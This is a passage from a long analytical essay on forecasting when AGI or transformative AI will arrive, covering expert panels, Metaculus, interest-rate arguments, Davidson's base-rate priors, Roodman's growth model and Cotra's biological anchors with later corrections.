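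The Institute corrected its wording. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, defended the design because nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", whereas a forecast of how people will vote in 2030 can be checked against the vote. He also said that the error has no large effect on the report's main findings, which rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts both points but would have asked for a direct probability as well, since that is what most readers want to know. Asking for both seems better, because without the direct probability nobody can tell whether a panelist doubts that progress will be rapid or distrusts the panel's judgment.

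Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, and panelists could not choose less progress than that. They may have treated the slow scenario as a sensible minimum even though they would have called it unlikely if asked about it separately.

The 2026 AGI question also depends on a vote. The 80% figure is the chance that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The difference between AGI existing and the panel agreeing that it does probably matters less here than it did for 2030, since the panel has decades to reach the right verdict. The forecast date could still be somewhat later than AGI's arrival, because a majority may take years to accept that a system qualifies.

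### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. It combines its users' probability curves into a community forecast that gives recent entries more weight. Many of the AGI dates that people quote come from two of its questions, both from 2020.

The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system to pass a fairly lenient Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The same system must also resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT college entrance exam, and learn to play an old Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. *When will the first general AI system be devised* is harder to satisfy. It requires the system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, a criterion repeated in a copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction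 market. The system must also answer expert-level exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from its instructions. Neither question has a requirement about cost or doing whole jobs, so a system could satisfy both and still not meet the LEAP definition.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus forecasts fell from about fifty years away to about five by 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. The forecasts have since moved both earlier and later.

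| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI: median (years ahead) | First general AI: median (years ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 (2) | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (5) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 (2) | June 2033 (7½) |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 (7) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (2) | – |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (1) | November 2030 (4) |

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that short forecasts became widespread in the field after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024 and early 2025. In the second half of 2025, many people moved their dates later than they had been before those models appeared. By the end of October, the median was October 2027 for the question on weakly general AI written by the user Anthony, and June 2033 for the question on the first general AI system. The second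 median had changed little by February 2026, when a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki showed April 2033.

The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) compared named forecasters and found that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 had moved to an earlier date. By contrast, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was still two years away in June 2026, as it had been in December 2024 and October 2025. A forecast that assumes the same chance of arrival each year produces this pattern for as long as the system has not arrived. The criteria may also contribute, because a qualifying system has to pass tests that its developers may have no interest in running.

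By October 26, 2026, Metaculus users had moved both medians earlier. They gave a 50% chance that the first general AI system would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036, and about a 25% chance that it would arrive later. These forecasts therefore give almost no support to an estimate of about thirty years. For weakly general AI, the 25% point was September 23, 2026, a month earlier, so users were in effect giving a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system already existed but had not yet been confirmed.

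Metaculus users' answers to related questions are not always consistent. On a third question, a smaller group put the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Added to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the larger group's median for the first general AI system. The robotics requirement might explain part of this, since a machine could be superintelligent and still be poor at physical tasks. Even so, the dates are better read as answers to separate questions than as a single timeline.

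These readings also predate METR's report on the pace of development at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz described many forecasters moving their dates earlier in response, and complained that they were reacting late to things the companies had already disclosed. When many people revise their forecasts after the same report, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

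In January 2023, a smaller group of experienced forecasters, Samotsvety (2023), gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041. To count as AGI, a system had to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. Samotsvety's good record comes mostly from questions settled within twelve months. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours adds that the group's members, unlike most superforecasters, are selected for their interest in AI.

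### What interest rates imply

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that long-term interest rates reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon, even though bond buyers don't name a year for AGI. "EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that market prices already reflect available information.

The argument uses real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who lend money put off spending it. If they expect AI to make everyone much richer, an extra dollar in thirty years will matter little to them, so they will want to save less and borrow more today. They also have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone, because they may never get to spend the money. Either way, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, which pushes real rates up. Low long-term real rates would then mean that investors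 expect neither outcome.

A standard formula from economics puts this as

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would be 30% a year, the interest rate would be 31%.

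Suppose an investor sees a 50% chance that within thirty years people will be either very rich or dead. Repayment in thirty years is worth almost nothing to this investor in half of all cases, so a loan must promise about twice the usual repayment, or about 2.3% a year extra. An investor who sees a 50% chance within ten years, and a constant yearly chance, would give the ordinary world only a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty years and would want eight times the usual repayment, or about 7.2% a year extra. These figures are somewhat too high, because a boom that started in year twenty-nine would have little time to make anyone rich.

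When the essay appeared, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5%, below even the 3% in the formula's ordinary case. Chow and colleagues suggested that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Through much of 2025 the same bonds yielded about 2.5%. Growing expectations of AI could account for part of that increase, but government borrowing and monetary policy also affect long-term rates, so nobody can determine AI's share from the yield alone. The increase is less than half of what the simple calculation requires for a thirty-year median.

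The later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses standard asset-pricing theory to make the same claim about both booms and catastrophes. One objection is that an interest rate combines many expectations. If investors gave some chance to an AI boom and some to decades of stagnation, the two could largely cancel out and leave rates looking normal.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so its effect on rates is unclear. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will be worth less in the future, as the formula assumes, but if growth brings new goods that people badly want, the dollar might be worth more. For example, someone who expects to buy an extra fifty years of life in 2050 has a strong reason to save now, and that saving would push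 rates down.

The catastrophe half of the argument assumes that people who expect disaster will save less and borrow more. But many will plan for the futures in which they survive, since their savings matter only in those, and others may not change their behavior.

One refinement may strengthen the argument. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models an economy in which labor income shifts from workers to AI, and each household's share of the automated labor depends on its wealth when AI arrives. Households therefore compete for wealth, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. If the model is roughly right, normal rates are even stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI soon.

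Bond traders may not have considered the timing of advanced AI at all. In the discussion of *AGI and the EMH*, one reader argued that their silence fits an efficient market if nobody can profit from better forecasts of AI. But investors could borrow long-term while real rates are low and gain if rates rise later. The profit would be useful only if other investors changed their minds in time, and a fund that has to show results every quarter would find it hard to wait that long.

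Investment in AI suggests earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues count capital spending as a useful signal because investors have their own money at stake. But a data center can pay for itself without AGI, so heavy spending is compatible with a wide range of dates. Interest rates favor later dates, but they are also weak evidence. Neither indicator can distinguish a median date twenty-five years away from one forty years away.

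### Scoring an event that happens once

AGI will arrive at most once, and a single outcome is weak evidence of who forecast well. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 50%. The less accurate forecaster gets the better Brier score if the event happens, so on a single question they have a 30% chance of scoring better. Over 25 unrelated questions of the same kind, that chance falls to about 10%, and over 100 questions to about 1%.

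Reliable accuracy scores can require months of waiting or more than a hundred questions that resolve soon. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other ways to identify skilled forecasters when tournament organizers can't do either. Some use forecasters' behavior or personal traits, while others compare their answers with those of their peers. Peer comparison gives quick results, but if nearly all AGI forecasters are wrong in the same direction, the few who are right will look like poor forecasters until AGI arrives.

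The practical substitute is to score people on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark results, and give more weight to those who do well. This can expose overconfidence and reward people who follow the field closely, but it can't establish that the same people are good at forecasting dates decades away. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours warns that skill at forecasting current events over short periods may not carry over to radically new events in the distant future. The superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than the AI experts did.

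Scoring also gives forecasters less incentive to be accurate when the dates are distant. Metaculus will not score a forecast of 2060 until the event happens or the question closes at the end of the next century, and by then most of the forecasters will be dead. In the meantime, only forecasts of early dates can be proved wrong. If AGI has not arrived by 2035, everyone who was confident of 2030 will have been wrong, but nobody who said 2060 will have been, whether or not they had good reasons.

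## Base rates: forecasting from how long people have tried

An insurer that knows only a driver's age can still set a premium, because it knows how often drivers of that age have accidents. That frequency is a base rate, and the group of similar cases it comes from is a reference class. Some forecasters treat AI the same way, ignoring what current systems can do and asking how often similar research efforts succeed after a given number of years. This "outside view" leaves out impressions of the latest models, so it offers a check on surveys and panels, whose members may all share the same impressions.

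Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed a detailed version of this approach for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what chance of AGI by a given year would be reasonable for someone who has been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began at a workshop at Dartmouth College. Once a year this person learns how many researchers work on AI, how much compute they use, and whether AGI exists yet, but knows little else.

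### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance *p* of rising every day, and that before the first day all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each sunrise makes higher values of *p* more likely. After *N* sunrises, the chance of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

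For AI, every year without AGI counts as a failure. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Seventy years have passed since 1956, so the chance for the coming year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of thirty more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 100/101 = 71/101,

which leaves about a 30% chance of AGI within thirty years.

In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. It is 83% if each attempt lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. The rule doesn't account for the fact that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Seventy years of failure have lowered the estimate a lot, but Davidson argues that it is still too high because it started far too high.

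Under Laplace's rule, an effort that has lasted seventy years has an even chance of lasting about seventy more. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month. Nobody would expect it to last only about another month, because most buildings stand for much longer.

### A more realistic starting point

Davidson's repair is to replace the initial 50% with a chosen first-trial probability, *f*, the chance that the very first year of work succeeds. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is

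1/(*n* + 1/*f*),

and the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *f* = 1/2. The table applies the formulas to a start in 1956, with *n* = 70 in 2026.

| First-trial probability *f* | Chance in the first ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the next year, as seen in 2026 | Chance in the next thirty years | Years from 2026 to a 50% chance |
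|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1.4% | 30% | 71 |
| 1/50 | 17% | 0.8% | 20% | 119 |
| 1/100 | 9% | 0.6% | 15% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 3% | 0.3% | 7.5% | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 1,069 |

Past failure matters much less when *f* is low. Seventy failed years cut Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72, but they cut a yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/370. A person who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries has learned little from its absence so far. Seventy years of failure are therefore a weak argument against AGI arriving soon, though they count against the view of anyone who would have expected it by now.

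No row has a median near thirty years. When each calendar year since 1956 counts as one attempt, the median wait is at least the seventy years that have already passed, whatever the value of *f*.

These formulas also determine how fast failure lowers the estimate. Davidson's general version is 1/(*n*/*v* + 1/*f*), where a smaller *v* makes each failure lower the estimate more. He prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1, and the choice within that range makes little difference when *f* is low.

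### Where the starting probability comes from

Of his reference classes, Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. An optimistic reading gives *f* = 1/50, or an even chance within about fifty years. But the list omits fields that failed, so his more cautious reading is 1/300, which gives a 25% chance in the first century.

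The other reference classes mostly set upper limits on *f*. Perhaps two technological changes in history have transformed work and society on the scale some people expect of AGI, which suggests an *f* below 1/130. Scientists are pursuing many other transformative technologies, and an *f* above 1/100 for each would imply more breakthroughs per decade than seems credible. AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any given year. That estimate is based on the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

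He settles on 1/300 and treats anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 as reasonable. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks other people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Judgments this rough can't distinguish one milestone from a somewhat harder one. Someone who asked first about expert-level AI and then about Einstein-level AI could easily choose the same *f* both times and get the same date.

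### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in the 1970s, when there were few researchers and computers were slow, probably contributed less toward AGI than a recent year. In a 2016 review of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser cited computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

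Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that people have put into AI. Going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts the same as going from 100,000 to 101,000, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find. A field that grows faster has more trials each year. He estimates typical growth at 4.3% a year, based on the American research workforce between 1930 and 2014, and growth in AI at about 11%, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field, so the seventy years since 1956 count as about 174 typical years and the next thirty as about 74. With *f* = 1/300, the thirty-year chance rises from 7.5% to about 14% if AI research keeps growing at that rate.

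In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI training run. To compare compute with research, Davidson uses progress on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score 44-fold, which is about five and a half halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. So he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. The result depends heavily on future spending. With *f* = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run by then costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. His central figure for compute is slightly higher still because he also includes variants based on the computation done by brains and by evolution, the idea behind the biological anchors models.

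| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combines the three, with an initial 10% weight on AGI being impossible. His central estimate of the chance of AGI is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Karnofsky gives the central figure for 2060 as 13%, far below the roughly 40% by 2050 that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain.

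### Extrapolating the world economy

Another outside view does give a date about thirty years ahead. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a model to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. The core equation sets the growth rate equal to *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is total output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so an economy ten times larger grows about three and a half times as fast, because more people and resources produce more ideas, which raise output. When *B* is above zero, the equation's output reaches infinity at a finite date. With random shocks included, the median date is 2047, twenty-seven years after the paper. Roodman reads this as a sign that growth could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy could collapse, rather than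 as a literal forecast of infinite output.

The main weakness of Roodman's model is that the feedback it relies on stopped more than a century ago. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* explains that after about 1880 people had fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer meant more people to have ideas. Growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI that could do research might restart the feedback, but then the date of the explosion depends on when such AI arrives and can't be used to predict it. The date also depends on the choice of equation. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) modeled long-run economic growth differently and put the shift to much faster growth roughly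 a century and a half away. Roodman's 2047 is therefore poor support for a thirty-year forecast, even though it is close to several survey medians.

### How much the choices matter

Davidson's method has a similar problem with when to start counting. One can argue for 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, or for the earliest societies, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then. The table shows the chance of AGI in the thirty years from 2026, counting each calendar year as one trial.

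| Start of the count | *f* = 1/2 | *f* = 1/50 | *f* = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 53% | 29% | 8.5% |
| 1956 | 30% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 5000 BC, early years weighted by technological progress | 12.5% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 5000 BC, all years equal | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In the last row, a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern computer science. Davidson's weighting corrects this by reducing the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 to 139 trials. The only combination that gives a median within thirty years pairs the latest start with the starting probability that produced absurd answers for 1956. At his preferred *f* of 1/300, the first three rows differ by only three percentage points, so the choice of *f* matters more than the start date.

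The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Davidson's reviewers suggested several others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold, which would give a much lower *f*. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the work, argues that the same prior should apply to mind reading and to large extensions of the human lifespan. Davidson replies that such goals deserve different inputs, since most have no large scientific field devoted to them, while the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible. This is a fair answer, but it brings back some of the detailed judgment that the method was supposed to avoid.

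A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, rejected the whole framework because AI research had no clear "first trial" whose chance of success, *f*, anyone could estimate. The reader is right that there was no clear first trial, but this matters less for the calculation. An *f* of 1/300 is equivalent to a median of 299 years from the start of the effort, and people can debate that number without picturing a first attempt. Davidson also tested models in which AGI requires many steps in sequence. These gave much lower yearly chances of AGI at first, but after about fifty years the chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

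### A floor and a burden of proof

The person in isolation knows only that none of the AI systems of 2023 to 2026 was AGI, so those years count as further failures and push the forecast later. Most people who watched the systems improve moved their dates earlier. Davidson presents his figures as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence. In 2021 he thought the gap between existing systems and tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, and that expert surveys and compute models should raise it for the coming decades.

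Karnofsky therefore discusses the result under the burden of proof, separately from his probability estimates. He thinks AGI arriving soon should not be too surprising, because AI research has a short history and its inputs are growing fast. Under the formula with a 1956 start, a sceptic who puts the chance below 1% for the next thirty years must assume an *f* under about 1/2,900, which means expecting at the outset that the work would take nearly three thousand years.

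A sceptic could argue for a probability below this floor if AGI needs several unrelated breakthroughs, all of them still missing. If there are three, and Laplace's rule gives each a 30% chance of arriving within thirty years, the chance of getting all three in that time is under 3%. This calculation assumes that progress on one is no evidence of progress on the others, which Davidson considers unrealistic.

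People who expect AGI within thirty years also need evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it must be. The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the recent evidence is if AGI will arrive within thirty years than if it won't. Raising a 20% prior to 50% takes a factor of four, and raising a 7.5% prior to 50% takes a factor of about twelve. Someone who thinks that today's systems could easily have appeared in a world where AGI is still centuries away will barely move from the prior. But if AI models are already speeding up AI research, as METR's researchers concluded at Anthropic, a factor of four seems easy to defend, while a factor of twelve needs a more detailed argument about what AI still lacks and how quickly it is gaining it.

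## Compute models: the biological anchors forecast

Davidson's isolated forecaster learns each year how much compute AI researchers use, but not how much they need. A compute model estimates how much they need and when a developer could pay for it. The fullest attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft of more than 200 pages that she wrote for Open Philanthropy. Its median forecast for transformative AI was 2052, thirty-two years later.

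Cotra measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. She asks when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single system whose copies would together count as transformative AI. She uses the growth-based definition, in which the world economy's growth rate rises from about 3% a year to about 30%. Her model estimates when such a system becomes affordable, but building it could take some years more.

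### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Drawing on a study by Joe Carlsmith, Cotra takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central estimate of the brain's computation. She multiplies this by ten because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that on this scale GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was slightly smaller than a mouse's brain.

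This gives the compute needed to run the model. Training takes far more, because the model has to process an enormous number of examples, and nobody knows how many a transformative model would need.

### Six estimates of the training cost

Cotra made six estimates of the training cost using the methods of 2020. She calls them anchors, since each starts from a biological quantity.

The lowest estimate of training compute is based on a human lifetime. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a newborn into a productive adult. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, only about ten times what it took to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn much more slowly than people: a human would need about a hundred lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. She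 also gave little or no weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because if those amounts were enough, someone would probably have trained such a profitable model already. The resulting median is 10²⁸ FLOP.

Three of the anchors assume an artificial neural network somewhat larger than the brain and use the formula

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* *P*^*α*.

*F* is the compute the model uses to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. *P* is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model. *K* *P*^*α* is the number of examples it must learn from, and Cotra estimates from existing systems that *K* is about 1,700 and *α* about 0.8. *H* is the training horizon, the number of seconds of experience the model must go through before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

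The training horizon is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be months or years for learning a new profession. Cotra was most uncertain about how long a horizon a transformative model would need. She argued for a long one because such a model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution probably developed that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. But a short horizon might be enough if developers can reward good intermediate steps, break long tasks into short ones, or rely on skills from short tasks carrying over to longer ones.

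If the horizon is about nine hours, *F* is 10¹⁶ and *P* is 3 × 10¹⁴, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, and the formula gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used a range of values for each input, and her median for this medium horizon is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. She also applied the formula to a much smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. This would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which could explain why nobody had done it.

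The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but sets the model's number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. Mice have genomes of about the same size, so by similar reasoning the video-game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars, and attempts to build one should already have succeeded.

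The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first nerve cells. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a tiny worm, that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, and that each did about 10,000 FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median training cost (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
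| Neural network, short horizon (about 30 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about a year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgments. In the last case, her model assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

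Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism was of this "ecumenical" approach. Suppose two anchors give equally wide bell curves on a scale of powers of ten, one centered on 10³¹ FLOP and the other on 10³⁸. Averaging them, as Cotra did, amounts to assuming that one is right and the other wrong, so both peaks remain. If both are instead noisy measurements of the same quantity, Bayesian reasoning would combine them into a single, narrower curve centered on about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The midpoint would be similar, but very early and very late dates would become much less likely.

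### Prices, algorithms and spending

The other half of the model forecasts what developers can afford. Cotra assumed that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest training run would cost $1 billion. After that, the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

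Better algorithms reduce the compute required. Cotra relied mainly on the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, which implies a halving every sixteen months. She assumed slower progress, a halving every two to three and a half years, because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test but not to a transformative model that nobody has trained. She also capped the total improvement for each anchor, at a thousandfold for the medium-horizon network. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component of the model.

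According to a 2022 summary of the results by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the chance that a transformative model would be affordable reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the estimated chances were probably too high for the next few years, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would find other routes to transformative AI.

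A rough calculation shows why the median is close to 2050. On Cotra's settings, the largest training run that year would cost about $500 billion and provide about 2 × 10³² FLOP. By then, better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon requirement to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which the run could meet. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome requirements would be lower still, while the long-horizon and evolution requirements would remain far too high. The four anchors the run could meet have a combined weight of 65%. Each covers a wide range of possible requirements, some of which would still exceed the run's compute, so the overall chance by 2050 is a little under 50%.

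### A simplified example

A much simpler calculation than Cotra's shows how strongly the date depends on the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose that a transformative model needs 10³⁴ FLOP and the largest training run available in 2020 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The gap is a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁰, or 10.5 powers of ten. If cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms together increase effective compute about 2.2-fold a year, or 0.35 powers of ten, closing the gap takes thirty years. If the increase is tenfold a year, it takes about ten and a half years.

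| Requirement (FLOP) | Gap in 2020 (powers of ten) | Years at 0.35 a year | Years at 1.0 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 7.5 | 21 | 7.5 |
| 10³⁴ | 10.5 | 30 | 10.5 |
| 10³⁸ | 14.5 | 41 | 14.5 |

The requirements in the first and last rows differ by a factor of ten million, roughly the gap between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors. Compute still reaches the highest requirement sooner at the fast growth rate than it reaches the lowest at the slow rate. The growth rate therefore matters at least as much as the requirement, though most of the argument about biological anchors has been over the requirement.

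### Cotra's revision to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One of her main reasons was that AI had progressed surprisingly fast. She had also come to think that training on short horizons might be enough, which favors the anchors that require less compute. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative too, so part of the ten-year shift comes from forecasting an easier milestone. Her estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the most mistaken of her inputs, but the revision did not come simply from raising it.

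In 2023, Davidson published a new version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. That moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### How the inputs held up

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the model's inputs with later data. His figures come from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's estimates for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for later years. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. She left out the growing length of training runs, which added somewhat to compute. Her large error was on algorithms. She expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimates 200%.

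| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest run | 4.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together | 5.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |

The first two columns follow from Cotra's settings, starting from 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Up to 2025, she expected compute to grow slightly faster than it did. Her forecast and Epoch AI's figure diverge after that, because she expected the growth in spending to slow.

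Alexander attributes the error on algorithms to the choice of test. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. ImageNet was a fairly easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while the most advanced systems still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had also adjusted the ImageNet rate downward, when an upward adjustment would have been more accurate.

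When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the median moved to 2030. The simplified example gives a similar result. With a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP and Cotra's figures for compute in 2025, her growth rates give about 2043. Correcting only her rate of algorithmic progress gives 2032, and also correcting compute growth gives 2030. This supports Alexander's claim that fixing one parameter would have brought the forecast close to today's shorter forecasts.

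However, the corrected date of 2030 assumes that Cotra's ceilings were also too low and that the trends in algorithms and compute both continue for several more years. At threefold a year, algorithms would have reached Cotra's limit of a thousandfold improvement by about 2026. If they then stopped improving, the requirement would stay at 10³¹ FLOP, which would become affordable in about 2041 with Cotra's compute growth or about 2033 with Epoch AI's. Limits on chips, power or money could also slow the growth of compute.

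Cotra's spending forecast was more accurate than one from people with more forecasting experience. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared her inputs with answers from the Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament's median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while Cotra forecast $1 billion for 2025. Using the tournament's figure would have made her median date much later and her error larger.

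Alexander also thinks that recent systems have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because they can already do tasks that take people seconds and are now working through tasks that take hours. But he seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's measures how much experience each training example requires, not the length of the tasks the finished system can do. If a model trained largely to predict the next word can do hours of work, that is evidence that short training horizons can be enough, as Cotra suggested in 2022. The medium-horizon anchor may overestimate the compute needed, in which case the corrected date is too late. Alexander is more convincing when he observes that the high and low anchors largely cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the result.

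### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He begins with an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but Moravec was wrong to expect human-level AI around the same time.

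Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things: how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Available compute follows a steady trend. Knowledge is much harder to measure, and he thinks researchers know almost nothing about how much compute each level requires. A serious error about any of the three would ruin the forecast.

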